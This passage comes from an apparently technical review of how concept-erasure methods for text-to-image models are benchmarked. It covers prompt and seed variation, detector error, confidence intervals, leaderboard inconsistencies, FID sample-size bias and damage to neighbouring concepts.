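| Base model | 94.3 | 76.8 | 52.9 | 39.4 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 29.5 | 18.6 | 34.5 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 38.3 | 19.5 | 29.3 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 26.2 | 37.6 | 33.3 |
| CA | 83.5 | 78.8 | 40.5 | 34.0 |

MACE almost eliminates objects when the prompt names them, but they still appear in 29.5% of images when the prompt describes them instead. UCE removes objects less well than MACE and ESD when prompts name them, but better than both when prompts describe them at length. For NSFW content, MACE is the best of the four methods when prompts name the content and the worst when they describe it at length, where it is only five points better than the base model.

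The base model generates NSFW content less often when prompted with long descriptions than with names, so a method can seem to work better on descriptions without removing anything more. CA's NSFW rate falls from 40.5% with names to 34.0% with descriptions, but the base model's rate falls by twice as much.

Pham and colleagues trace the problem to unlearning methods' use of keywords to specify their target. They argue that a keyword covers only a narrow part of a concept, since people can refer to the same thing in many ways. They also argue that a keyword can overlap with neighbouring concepts, so that erasing "man" damages "woman".

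Pham and colleagues address this by training on many contexts. A standard method teaches the model to treat an actor's name like "a man". The diversified version teaches it to treat "the actor waving" like "a man waving", and does the same for other contexts, usually 20 per concept in total. For methods such as UCE, which edit the attention layers, using whole prompts would also erase the contexts, so they instead mix a tiny amount of other concepts' embeddings into the target's embedding, which keeps a weight of 0.999.

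One of the concepts tested was the video-game character Mario. A vision-language model rated how closely each image resembled him, on a scale converted to 0–100. AP, a fine-tuning method that tries to protect the concepts most at risk from erasure, scored 12.70 on the full set of prompts and 38.13 on the prompts that leave out his name. A benchmark that reports only the average would hide this difference.

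Diversified training, which uses more varied text, lowered AP's average to 8.60, but the score without the name fell only to 33.75, so most of the weakness remained. On I2P, the same change cut nudity detections from 355 to 172 for AP and from 377 to 212 for ESD, but the count rose from 39 to 49 for ACE, another fine-tuning method.

HUB's translated prompts test whether erasure carries over to other languages. For NSFW content, the rate at which the base model generates it falls from 64.7% in English to 32.2% in translation, presumably because the model handles these languages less well. The rate also falls for six of the seven unlearning methods. A low score in another language may therefore reflect only the model's weakness in that language, not erasure.

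MACE is the exception. Its rate on translated prompts is 35.4%, above the base model's. But MACE's rate barely changes under any condition, at 34.4% in English and 36.0% under Ring-A-Bell, while the base model's ranges from 32.2% to 79.6%. The translated result therefore doesn't show that MACE works only in English. MACE's images after NSFW unlearning also match ordinary captions very poorly. Q16 may be flagging about a third of these damaged images regardless of the prompt, but confirming this would require looking at them.

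Celebrities are a better test of how a prompt's language affects erasure, because their names stay much the same in translation. The base model draws the right person in 62.8% of images in English and 68.6% in the other languages. With CA, the rate rises from 2.2% in English to 12.8% in the other languages, so its erasure depends partly on the English words around the name. HUB's five languages are all European and use the Latin alphabet, so these results are weak evidence for Chinese, Arabic or Hindi.

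### Twenty seeds instead of one

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, from September 2026, tested how much the choice of seed matters for nudity. Its researchers, at Sharif University of Technology and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, took 200 random prompts from the nudity part of the Six-CD benchmark. They ran every method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, first with the benchmark's fixed seed (200 images per method) and then with 20 random seeds per prompt (4,000 images per method). An image counted as a failure if the Open-NSFW2 classifier scored it above 0.5.

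They also calculated a re-emergence rate. They took the prompts that had seemed safe on the fixed seed, ran them with 20 different seeds, and measured the share of the new images that showed nudity.

| Method | Failures on the fixed seed, of 200 | Failures on 20 seeds, of 4,000 | Re-emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 169 (84.5%) | 3,408 (85.2%) | 70% |
| FMN | 152 (76.0%) | 3,245 (81.1%) | 55% |
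| SAFREE | 82 (41.0%) | 1,436 (35.9%) | 31% |
| UCE | 71 (35.5%) | 1,339 (33.5%) | 25% |
| EAP | 65 (32.5%) | 1,142 (28.6%) | 25% |
| MACE | 61 (30.5%) | 1,235 (30.9%) | 22% |
| Receler | 39 (19.5%) | 693 (17.3%) | 12% |
| ESD | 28 (14.0%) | 510 (12.8%) | 7% |
| ACE | 28 (14.0%) | 491 (12.3%) | 4% |
| SalUn | 4 (2.0%) | 88 (2.2%) | 1% |

EAP is the method that Pham and colleagues call AP. FMN (Forget-Me-Not) weakens the model's attention to the concept, and SalUn retrains only the weights that matter most for that concept. SalUn has by far the fewest failures, but also the worst FID and CLIP score in the study.

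The paper's introduction reports nearly 1,000 failures among 4,000 images and re-emergence in up to 55% of generations. The counts for individual methods range from 88 to 3,245, and none is close to 1,000. The 55% is for FMN, which had already failed on 152 of the 200 prompts with the fixed seed, so it was already clearly unsafe. UCE's 25% and ESD's 7% are better examples of what a single seed can miss.

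New seeds barely change the average failure rates. ESD's rate goes from 14.0% to 12.8%, and the largest change for any method is about five points. The ranking hardly changes either. EAP and MACE swap places, and ESD and ACE are no longer tied. One would expect this if the fixed seeds are a fair sample of the noise. One seed per prompt worked well here for ranking methods by their average on a given list of prompts.

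The average rate works much less well for deciding whether a particular prompt is safe. ESD passed on 172 prompts, and a rate of 7% over 20 seeds per prompt means about 240 images with nudity. These could come from as few as a dozen prompts or be spread over all 172. A user who gets a harmless image can try again, so by the repeated-trial formula even a small chance per image adds up.

A prompt that passes on the fixed seed seems much less likely to fail on other seeds, but it can still fail. If the 20 seeds are the same in both calculations, the 28 prompts that failed for ESD on the fixed seed produced about 270 of the 510 failures. That means they fail on roughly half of all seeds, compared with 7% for the prompts that passed.

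The noise here is an ordinary random draw, unlike the inverted latents in M-ErasureBench, so the test involves no attack. Anyone using a website that picks a new seed for each request unknowingly runs the same test.

The researchers blame the way most fine-tuning methods train. These methods also draw random noise at each step, and for much of it the concept would not appear anyway, so many updates have nothing to remove. The proposed fix, Adaptive Noise Sampling, generates images from 20 noise samples, scores them with a classifier, and trains on the four with the highest scores. A sample with score aᵢ gets the weight

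wᵢ = aᵢ ÷ (ā + γ)

where ā is the mean score of the 20 and γ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With this change, ESD's failures on 20 seeds fell from 510 to 201 and ACE's from 491 to 60. Re-emergence fell by 67% on average over the four methods that the researchers modified.

The researchers test their own method, but with some useful safeguards. They use NudeNet to guide training and Open-NSFW2 to score the results, so the method can't succeed just by exploiting errors in the classifier it was trained with. People also judged 2,000 images per method, and their judgements largely agreed with the automatic results. The researchers acknowledge that 20 seeds can miss very rare failures.

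### Tuning to a public test

When prompts and seeds are public, researchers can, even in good faith, adjust a method until it does well on them. Most methods have several settings, and if a team chooses them by looking at the test score, it publishes the best score from several attempts.

Kim and colleagues openly report testing three values for each of three settings that control which harmless concepts their method, ReCARE, protects. In each case, the value they adopted had the lowest ASR under the CCE attack, 11.14%, which is also their main result. The other values gave ASRs between 12.95% and 15.36%. On new prompts, ReCARE's ASR might well be closer to that range, although even 15.36% would beat the 19.55% of STEREO, the next-best method.

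When choosing the setting that balances erasure against preservation, the researchers rejected two values with slightly lower ASRs because these preserved harmless concepts less well. They also excluded their evaluation prompts from the CCE attack's training data. A separate set of prompts for choosing the settings would have made the final score more convincing.

It is harder to tell whether a whole field has tuned its methods to I2P. SLD, which comes from the team that compiled I2P, ranks first on I2P's prompts but third on HUB's. Tuning could explain this, but so could the difference in subject matter between the two prompt sets. A better check would use new prompts collected in the same way as I2P's. If the methods did clearly worse on those than on I2P's while the base model did not, tuning would be the likely cause.

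### What the remedies would cost

Using more seeds is the easiest remedy. In their NSFW test, Wei and colleagues measured about 2.5 seconds per image for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 7.5 seconds for ESD. At those speeds, running 142 prompts with 20 seeds each (2,840 images) would take two to six hours on one graphics card. The full I2P list with 20 seeds would take 65 to 196 hours.

Repeating an attack over many seeds takes a lot of compute. UnlearnDiffAtk needs about 62 GPU-hours for 142 prompts with one seed each, so 20 seeds would take about 1,240 GPU-hours per method. A leaderboard could use many seeds for the pre-attack ASR and keep a single seed for the attack.

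Hidden prompts would prevent direct tuning, but the maintainers would then have to run every test themselves, as the UnlearnDiffAtk maintainers already do. A hidden list as long as their public nudity list would take another 62 GPU-hours per method. The larger drawback is that outsiders could no longer inspect the prompts. Moon and colleagues were able to show how weak I2P is only because its prompts are public. A team could also learn about a hidden list by submitting many versions and comparing the scores, so the maintainers would have to limit the number of entries. Publishing one list and hiding another would keep some of the benefits of both, and a large gap between a method's two scores would suggest that it had been tuned to the public list.

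Replacing the prompts regularly also limits tuning, and it lets the maintainers publish each old list once they retire it. But scores from old and new lists are not comparable unless someone retests the old methods. Retesting the eleven methods on the UnlearnDiffAtk board for nudity would take about 680 GPU-hours for each new list of 142 prompts. Without an attack, testing eleven methods on 1,000 new prompts would take about a day at ESD's speed.

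New prompts also need checking. Wei and colleagues had people confirm that their indirect descriptions bring the right concept to mind. Pham and colleagues automated a similar check for their training prompts by generating several images per prompt with different seeds and keeping only the prompts that reliably produced the concept. This automatic check would also work for a test list, as long as a different detector scores the final results.

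With a limited number of images, maintainers have to choose between more prompts and more seeds. Running 4,000 prompts with one seed each usually gives a better estimate of the average failure rate than running 200 prompts with 20 seeds each, because prompts differ so much from one another. But finding out how often a prompt that passed once will fail with another seed requires running it with many seeds. A benchmark could run one seed on a long list of prompts and 20 seeds on a random sample of 100 of them, which would add 2,000 images per method, or 1.5 to 4 hours of computing.

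## How much of the difference between two scores is real?

Two methods tested with the same prompts and attack can still get different scores for reasons unrelated to unlearning. The detector may misjudge some images, and a short list of prompts may favour one method by chance. A longer list reduces the role of chance but does not correct the detector's mistakes.

### What the detectors look for

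NudeNet searches an image for body parts and gives each one a label, such as "exposed belly", and a score between 0 and 1. Researchers choose which labels count as nudity and how high the score must be. Q16 works on the whole image. It uses CLIP to compare the image with two learned text embeddings, one for safe and one for harmful content, and gives a probability that the image is inappropriate. This probability doesn't distinguish nudity from violence.

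On a given set of images, raising the threshold can only lower the ASR. It removes false alarms, but the detector also misses more real cases. Papers from 2026 set NudeNet's threshold anywhere from 0.45 to 0.8:

- *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* follows UnlearnDiffAtk and counts any exposed body part above 0.45.
- *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses 0.6 and includes exposed feet, armpits and bellies.
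- *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses 0.7 and counts only female breasts, genitals and the anus.
- *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to offset NudeNet's many false alarms at lower thresholds.

A picture of someone in sandals and a short top could therefore count as a failure in one paper and as harmless in another. The rule can even differ within one library. Eval-Learn's *ASR I2P* gives a threshold of 0.5 for I2P, but the library uses 0.45 for P4D.

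The counting rule can also change how effective a method seems compared with the base model. Kim and colleagues, who don't count feet, armpits or bellies, found that MACE reduced detections on I2P from the base model's 209 to 74, or 35% of the original count. Under the broader count of Miksa and colleagues, only 15% remained. The two teams may have run MACE differently, but MACE may also be better at removing bare feet and bellies than explicit nudity.

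Style tests have a similar problem. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* counts an image as a Van Gogh if his name is among the classifier's ten most likely artists. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, count it only if the classifier ranks him first. Both papers cite UnlearnDiffAtk as the source of their rule. With 129 styles, random guessing would put Van Gogh in the top ten about 8% of the time.

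### How often the detectors are wrong

Liu and colleagues tested several detectors on images that Stable Diffusion generated from prompts with and without the target concept. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Detector | Target | Share of target images found | False alarms on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Nudity | 56.9% | 0.2% |
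| Q16 | Nudity | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| CLIP, "nude" or "properly dressed" | Nudity | 99.4% | 44% |
| ResNet-50 | Parachute | 70.2% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Church | 75.8% | 0% |

NudeNet misses more than two in five nude images, so an ASR based on it would be far too low. Some of these misses may be labelling errors. If Liu and colleagues labelled the images by their prompts, the "nude" set would include images in which the model hadn't drawn any nudity. Using CLIP to pick which of two phrases better fits an image produces the opposite error, flagging almost all the nude images but also 44% of the others.

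Q16's 5.8% on Liu and colleagues' nudity images is hard to reconcile with HUB, where Q16 flags 64.7% of the base model's images across nudity, violence and disturbing content. If it flagged only 6% of HUB's nudity images, it would have to flag about 94% of the violent and disturbing ones. Either Q16 works much better on HUB's nudity images than on Liu and colleagues', or HUB's NSFW score depends almost entirely on violence and disturbing content.

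False alarms are much more common in some other tests. In *TEA* (2026), NudeNet flagged 67.90% of the images that unmodified FLUX.1-dev generated from MMA-Diffusion prompts, while LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge whether images are safe, flagged 11.50%. Examples generated after unlearning show clothed people whom NudeNet flagged for a bare shoulder, midriff or upper chest. *TEA* suggests that Flux's realistic skin and higher resolution may make such mistakes more likely. If so, false alarms could also have inflated the ASRs that Lee and colleagues measured on Flux.

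These results don't necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues' rate of 0.2%. Their harmless images came from ordinary prompts with no nudity. Attack prompts produce many more borderline images, which a detector is more likely to misclassify.

Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet often flags censored or non-explicit images, so they replaced it with a judge built on LlavaGuard that looks for recognisable explicit nudity. Under the UnlearnDiffAtk attack, this judge detects nudity for 5.6% of prompts with ESD, compared with 76.05% on the leaderboard. The two figures come from separate attack runs, so the judge may not explain the whole gap. But the base model's attack success rate is also only 39.8% in their test.

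The new judge also suits Xiang and colleagues' own method, which sometimes draws a blur or a censor-like texture over the body. Whether a blurred nude counts as successful unlearning depends partly on the definition. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* rescores the same images with different detectors and similarly notes that two judges may disagree because one uses a stricter definition of harmful content.

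### When does the ranking survive a bad detector?

For characters and styles, Moon and colleagues use a vision-language model as HUB's detector. They show it three images that the base model generated for a prompt, then the unlearned model's image for the same prompt, and ask whether the concept is still there. The detector correctly detected the concept in 83.2% of the Disney character images that contained it and 82.5% of the style images that did, which they report as its accuracy. It also detected the concept in 1.5% of the character images and 4.7% of the style images that did not contain it.

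The style test used movements such as Impressionism, but HUB's targets are individual painters. Results also depended on the vision-language model. When Moon and colleagues replaced InternVL with Qwen, recognition of Japanese ukiyo-e prints rose from 73% to 96%, while recognition of Expressionism fell from 92% to 58%. These figures don't apply to harmful content, for which HUB uses Q16.

Moon and colleagues accept that scores from large models may be wrong in absolute terms, but they believe that the differences between methods are still meaningful. Some simple algebra shows when this is true. Let t be the true share of images that show the concept, r the share of those images that the detector finds, and f the share of other images that it wrongly flags. Then

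measured rate = r · t + f · (1 − t)

If r and f are the same for two methods with true rates t₁ and t₂, the difference between their measured rates is

(r − f) · (t₁ − t₂)

As long as r is larger than f, the method with the lower true rate also gets the lower score, but the scores differ by less than the true rates do. With NudeNet's figures in the table above, a true difference of 20 points would appear as about 11.

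*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* supports this defence. Its researchers scored their 20-seed nudity test with both Open-NSFW2 and NudeNet:

| Method | Failures by Open-NSFW2 | Failures by NudeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 85.2% | 67.5% |
| UCE | 33.5% | 17.2% |
| EAP | 28.6% | 9.9% |
| Receler | 17.3% | 6.3% |
| ESD | 12.8% | 5.3% |
| ACE | 12.3% | 5.7% |

Only ESD and ACE swap places when the detector changes from Open-NSFW2 to NudeNet, and they are nearly tied under both. The size of a lead is less stable than the ranking. UCE has 17% more failures than EAP under Open-NSFW2 but 74% more under NudeNet.

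The two detectors also give fairly similar results for the paper's own training method, which uses NudeNet for guidance. The method reduced ESD's failures by 61% when measured with Open-NSFW2 and by 56% with NudeNet, so training with NudeNet did not give ESD an unfair advantage when NudeNet was also used for scoring. For ACE, the reductions were 88% with Open-NSFW2 and 92% with NudeNet.

The defence fails if r or f depends on the unlearning method. Suppose one method leaves nudity in 10% of its images and NudeNet performs as it did for Liu and colleagues. The measured rate is then about 6%. Suppose a second method leaves nudity in only 4% of its images but blurs many bodies, and NudeNet wrongly flags 15% of its harmless images. Its measured rate is about 17%, so it ranks below the first method even though it removes more nudity.

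Distorted images can also make a method look too good. HUB instructs the vision-language model to answer "don't know" if an image only partly resembles the concept. If only "yes" answers count as failures, a method that still draws Mickey Mouse, but badly, is counted as having removed him. Celebrity detectors can make a method look worse than it is. Xiang and colleagues inspected all eight images in which a detector had recognised Taylor Swift after three text attacks on their model, and found that none looked like her.

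Benchmark maintainers can check for this problem by having people label a random sample of each method's images. The labels give separate estimates of r and f for each method, and rearranging the formula gives a corrected rate:

t = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

The sample has to include images the detector passed as well as those it flagged, because otherwise the maintainers can't estimate how many it missed.

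### How far can chance move a score?

Even a perfect detector would leave some uncertainty, because a benchmark tests only a sample of possible prompts. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If one repeated the test on many random samples and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a measured rate p on n prompts, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

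[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

On the *UnlearnDiffAtk* leaderboard, AdvUnlearn has a post-attack ASR of 21.13% for nudity, or 30 of 142 prompts. SalUn has 11.27%, or 16 of 142. The intervals are about 15–29% for AdvUnlearn and 7–18% for SalUn.

These intervals overlap, but the methods can still differ by more than chance would explain. The measured difference is 9.9 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 18 points, assuming the two tests are independent. SalUn's advantage is therefore probably real, but it could be very small.

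Both methods start from the same prompts, so a paired comparison would be better. If AdvUnlearn failed on all 16 prompts that SalUn failed on, plus 14 others, the interval for the difference would narrow to about 5–15 points. If the two methods failed on completely different prompts, it would be about 1–19 points. The leaderboard doesn't publish results for individual prompts, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

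Smaller gaps on the leaderboard are weak evidence of a real difference between methods. UCE's ASR is 79.58% and ESD's is 76.05%, a difference of five prompts. The interval for this difference runs from 6 points in UCE's favour to 13 in ESD's. An unpaired test would need more than 1,000 prompts per method to reliably separate two methods whose true scores are this close. At UnlearnDiffAtk's speed, even 1,000 prompts would take about 440 GPU-hours per method.

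The object tasks have 50 prompts each, so each prompt counts for two percentage points. For the tench, AdvUnlearn has an ASR of 4% and ScissorHands, another fine-tuning method, has 8%. That is a difference of two prompts, and the confidence intervals, about 1–13% and 3–19%, overlap.

In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, the ranking of three unlearning methods changed when more seeds were used per prompt. With one seed, NudeNet found failures in 7 of 200 images for Receler, 9 for ESD and 11 for ACE. With 20 seeds, Receler had the most failures, with 251 of 4,000, compared with 212 for ESD and 227 for ACE. The order is still uncertain, because the interval for the difference between Receler and ESD is about 0 to 2 percentage points if the images are treated as independent.

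HUB's scores vary much less by chance because its prompt lists are larger. Moon and colleagues ran its NSFW tests five times with different seeds. The standard deviation was at most 0.4 percentage points for ordinary prompts and usually larger for attack prompts, reaching 2.6 points for CA.

The repeated runs also show that some ranks are really ties. On ordinary NSFW prompts, ESD (34.3%) is ahead of MACE (34.4%) in the main results, but MACE (34.2%) is ahead of ESD (34.4%) when the repeated runs are averaged. Under attack, MACE's lead over Receler falls from 2.9 points in the main results to 0.7 in the repeated runs, which is less than Receler's standard deviation of 1.4.

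This exercise measures only the effect of the seeds. If Q16 misses a certain kind of image, it will miss it in all five runs, and the results will agree closely while being wrong. The prompts also came from the same language model each time. Confidence intervals don't account for a biased prompt list or a poor detector either.

### Scores that do not fit the number of prompts

A percentage can reveal the size of the sample behind it. The nudity test has 142 prompts, according to Zhang and colleagues, so every score should be a whole number divided by 142. On the UnlearnDiffAtk board, three post-attack scores cannot be:

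| Method | Nudity score | Closest values with 142 prompts | Fits 118 prompts | Van Gogh score | Fits 41 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | 85.59% | 85.21%, 85.92% | 101 | 87.8% | 36 |
| RECE | 75.42% | 75.35%, 76.06% | 89 | 70.73% | 29 |
| MACE | 74.57% | 73.94%, 74.65% | 88 | 58.53% | 24 |

MACE's two percentages fit if they were truncated rather than rounded. With the stated 50 prompts, the Van Gogh test would give only even percentages. The same methods' scores before the attack do fit 142 prompts for nudity and 50 for Van Gogh. For example, RECE's 13.38% for nudity is 19 of 142.

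Judging by the arithmetic, these three methods seem to have been attacked on fewer prompts, but the leaderboard doesn't explain why. Removing the prompts that worked without an attack can't be the reason, since that would leave a different number for each method.

On the church task, RECE's 60.97% and SAFREE's 68.3% also fit 41 prompts. A content filter would be unlikely to remove exactly nine prompts from both the Van Gogh and church lists, so a technical cause seems more plausible. For example, a program might have split each list into six batches and lost the results of one. Losing a full batch would remove 24 nudity prompts, leaving 118, and nine prompts from each of the other lists, leaving 41.

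However, Xiang and colleagues seem to have used 118 nudity prompts in parts of their test. Their base model's 35.6% on ordinary prompts is consistent with 42 of 118 prompts, while ESD's 5.6% under UnlearnDiffAtk is consistent with 8 of 142. Most of their Van Gogh results are consistent with a list of 50 prompts. A shorter nudity list may therefore be in circulation.

The board's ASR of 77% for CA (listed as AC) on Van Gogh also fits neither list, since it would mean 38.5 successful attacks from 50 prompts or 31.6 from 41. Xiang and colleagues' table has the same 77%, so they may have copied it from the board.

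The missing prompts matter because the board ranks these methods against others tested on the full list. If the 118 nudity prompts are part of the 142, RECE's ASR on the full list could be from 62.7% (if the attack failed on all 24 missing prompts) to 79.6% (if it succeeded on all of them). So RECE could be 13 points better than ESD or almost four points worse.

### How many images are behind the eval-unlearn scores?

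The *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard* does not list the number of images, but its July 2026 scores suggest very small samples. All I2P scores are multiples of 0.02, and all Ring-A-Bell scores are multiples of 0.1. The non-zero MMA-Diffusion scores are 0.08, 0.17, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.5, which are all multiples of 1/12, rounded to two decimal places. The smallest samples that could produce these scores are 50 images for I2P, 10 for Ring-A-Bell and 12 for MMA-Diffusion.

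The library's defaults are different. *ASR I2P* and eval-learn's *ASR Ring-A-Bell* both give a limit of 500 prompts. According to eval-learn's *MMA-Diffusion*, that attack starts from five prompts for nudity and produces three candidates for each, 15 in total. The maintainers probably used smaller settings for the board, perhaps to save time. eval-learn's *Demos & Tutorials* refers readers to notebooks and a configuration file for reproducing published results, but does not state how many images the board used.

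Mansi and colleagues say that the leaderboard's runs are logged with full hyperparameters. The library also outputs the number of flagged images and the total. If the maintainers kept these records, they could add the counts to the leaderboard without rerunning anything.

With so few images, a score of zero is weak evidence of safety. When no image fails, the upper end of the Wilson interval is

z² ÷ (n + z²)

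For 0 failures in 10 tests, the upper end is 3.84 ÷ 13.84, or about 28%. A method that really fails 28% of the time would have a 4% chance of passing all ten tests. The upper end is about 24% for 0 failures in 12 tests and 7% for 0 in 50.

Eight of the board's twelve methods score zero under Ring-A-Bell, and the worst, CA, scores 0.2, apparently two failures in ten images. Even this gap could easily be due to chance. If two equally safe methods generated ten images each and two of the 20 images were failures, both failures would come from the same method 47% of the time. AdvUnlearn's score of 0.25 under MMA-Diffusion, apparently 3 failures in 12, has a confidence interval of about 9–53%.

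Running the I2P test with the default limit of 500 prompts would take about an hour per method, at the 7.5 seconds per image that Wei and colleagues measured for ESD. With 500 prompts, a score of zero would have an upper limit of 0.8%.

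## How is damage to the rest of the model measured?

Three of the twelve methods on the *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard* (ESD, TraSCE and Concept Steerers) have an ASR of zero in every test the board displays. They also have the highest FIDs and the lowest CLIP scores. A model that can hardly draw people can't draw nude people either, so an ASR of zero may be a sign of damage. Most benchmarks therefore also test the model on harmless prompts.

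### The usual test and what it misses

The harmless prompts are usually COCO captions, which describe everyday photographs. Testers score the resulting images with FID and the CLIP score. The *UnlearnDiffAtk* board uses 10,000 captions, while Moon and colleagues and Kim and colleagues use 30,000.

FID compares only the mean and covariance of the image features in each set, so damage to a few kinds of image barely changes it. Suppose unlearning ruins images of bananas, which 1% of the captions ask for. If every banana image moves by d in feature space, the mean of all images moves by only 0.01d. When FID is measured against the base model's images, its first term, the squared distance between the means, is then 0.0001‖d‖², compared with ‖d‖² if every image had moved by d. When FID is measured against real photographs, it can even fall, because the shift may bring the two means closer together.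 The average CLIP score also changes little, falling by only 0.1 points if the images for 1% of captions lose 10 points each.

When Kim and colleagues used MACE to remove Van Gogh's style, FID improved from the base model's 14.12 to 12.60. But the model's score on a separate test of whether it could still draw stars, which often appear in Van Gogh's pictures, fell from 0.89 to 0.05.

Measuring the distance to the base model's images avoids part of this problem. In Moon and colleagues' comparison of seven methods, MACE has the best average FID over all concepts against real photographs, but only the fifth best against the base model's images. Its images are about as close to photographs as they were before unlearning, but they have changed more than those of four other methods.

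### Why FID rises when there are few images

If a model's images followed exactly the same distribution as the photographs, its true FID would be zero. With only N generated images, the mean of their features would still be slightly off by chance, and the squared error would average the total variance of the features divided by N. FID squares this error, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

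The covariance term makes this worse. Inception gives each image 2,048 features, so the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate. Fifty images can vary in at most 49 independent directions. The model seems to produce no variety in the other 1,999, and FID counts this as a difference from the photographs.

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the average result for N images is approximately

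FID + K/N

where K depends on the model. Using the same N for every model is therefore not enough for a fair comparison. They trained two image generators with the same architecture, and which one had the better FID depended on N. Repeating the test doesn't reveal the problem either. With 50,000 images, repeated runs had a standard deviation of only about 0.05, but they all shared the same bias. Chong and Forsyth worked with GANs, an older kind of image generator, but their argument applies to any model.

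Their remedy is to calculate FID for several values of N, fit a straight line against 1/N and read off the value where 1/N is zero. Testers can draw the smaller samples from images they have already generated, so this takes little extra computing. They can also use a different measure. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) notes that FID has no unbiased estimator and proposes a related distance, KID, that does. Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, use CMMD, a distance based on CLIP features that gives stable results with fewer images. They also object that FID's Inception network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled object photographs, and so suits few prompts outside COCO.

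The effect is already visible between 30,000 and 10,000 captions. Kim and colleagues measured an FID of 14.12 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 30,000 captions, and *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) reports 17.87 for the same model with 10,000. If the number of images explains the whole difference, K is about 56,000, and the same undamaged model would have an FID of about 68 with 1,000 images and 125 with 500. These estimates are rough, because the two teams may also have used different settings and the formula is less accurate for small N.

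### The same methods on two leaderboards

Five methods appear on both the UnlearnDiffAtk board for nudity and the eval-unlearn board, whose scores here date from July 2026.

| Method | FID, UnlearnDiffAtk | FID, eval-unlearn | CLIP score, UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIP score, eval-unlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 16.9 | 133.17 | 0.239 | 26.35 |
| UCE | 17.1 | 129.66 | 0.309 | 27.16 |
| ESD | 18.18 | 242.05 | 0.302 | 21.36 |
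| SAFREE | 19.28 | 133.61 | 0.259 | 26.27 |
| AdvUnlearn | 19.34 | 126.15 | 0.290 | 25.83 |

AdvUnlearn has the worst FID of the five methods on one leaderboard and the best on the other. ESD's CLIP score ranks second on one leaderboard and last on the other.

The eval-unlearn board may have used few images for FID, as it seems to have done for its ASRs. According to eval-learn's *FID*, the library uses 1,000 images by default, and scores from 50 or fewer images are not meaningful. The same page gives 10–30 as the normal range for unmodified Stable Diffusion and treats anything above 50 as serious degradation. All twelve methods on the board score 126.15 or higher, but a small sample is a more likely explanation for most of these scores than serious damage to the model. The rough estimate above suggests that even the base model could exceed 50 with the default 1,000 images.

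The leaderboard has no row for the base model, although Mansi and colleagues state that the library can run any model hosted on Hugging Face. Such a row would show how much of each score comes from the test itself.

Sample size alone probably doesn't explain ESD's result. Its FID is more than 100 points above those of the other four methods, and its CLIP score is also clearly lower. The maintainers may have run ESD at a strength that damaged the model more. Several other settings could also differ between the boards:

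- **Photographs:** eval-unlearn uses the 2017 edition of COCO, and its limit on images also reduces the number of real photographs.
- **Image processing:** programs shrink images in different ways before passing them to Inception. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) reports that such choices can lead to very different FIDs.
- **Precision:** eval-unlearn generates images with 16-bit numbers to save memory.
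- **CLIP version:** different versions give scores on different scales, as eval-learn's *CLIP Score* warns.

A method's FID can differ between studies even when the number of captions is the same. Komaei Koma and colleagues also used 10,000 COCO captions and Stable Diffusion 1.4, but measured 49.49 for ScissorHands and 73.11 for EraseDiff, while the UnlearnDiffAtk board lists 128.53 and 233. They also found ESD slightly better than UCE (17.96 against 18.24), while the board lists UCE as better by about one point. A one-point difference in FID is therefore weak evidence that one method preserves the model better. On the UnlearnCanvas board of Zhang and colleagues, which tests a fine-tuned model on styles and objects, UCE's FID is 182.01.

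### Do neighbouring concepts survive?

HUB tests for damage close to the removed concept using the 100 dictionary words nearest to each target, with ten images per word. The last column below shows the average result over HUB's four categories.

| Method | Images showing a banana after removal of Pikachu | Images showing the neighbouring concept |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 of 10 | 59.2% |
| UCE | 6 of 10 | 53.5% |
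| CA | 4 of 10 | 52.8% |
| SLD | 5 of 10 | 50.2% |
| Receler | 1 of 10 | 31.6% |
| MACE | 4 of 10 | 30.6% |
| ESD | 2 of 10 | 26.0% |
| SA | 2 of 10 | 13.1% |

Pikachu is a yellow cartoon creature, and removing it also damaged images of bananas, lemons and yellow birds. One banana in MACE's images had the wrong colour. The averages in the last column are stronger evidence than these examples, because Moon and colleagues picked the words by hand and used only ten images for each.

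FID barely reflects this damage. When ESD removes characters such as Pikachu, FID rises only from 13.2 to 14.0, but the share of images that show the neighbouring concept falls from 57.8% to 32.9%. For NSFW concepts, that share falls from 60.9% to 12.4%. The NSFW result is harder to interpret because a developer may also want the model to forget some of the words nearest to "nudity".

*EraseBench* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) chose the neighbours by how they relate to the target. They include similar objects (tigers for a cat), similar artists (Cézanne for Van Gogh), related types within the same category (koi for goldfish), and pairs that people often mention together (the sun and the moon). The benchmark has more than 100 concepts and 1,000 prompts, with ten seeds per prompt. CLIP classifies the images, and the table gives the percentage that it recognised as the requested concept.

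| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Similar artists | Related types | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 92.1 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 65.1 | 70.6 |
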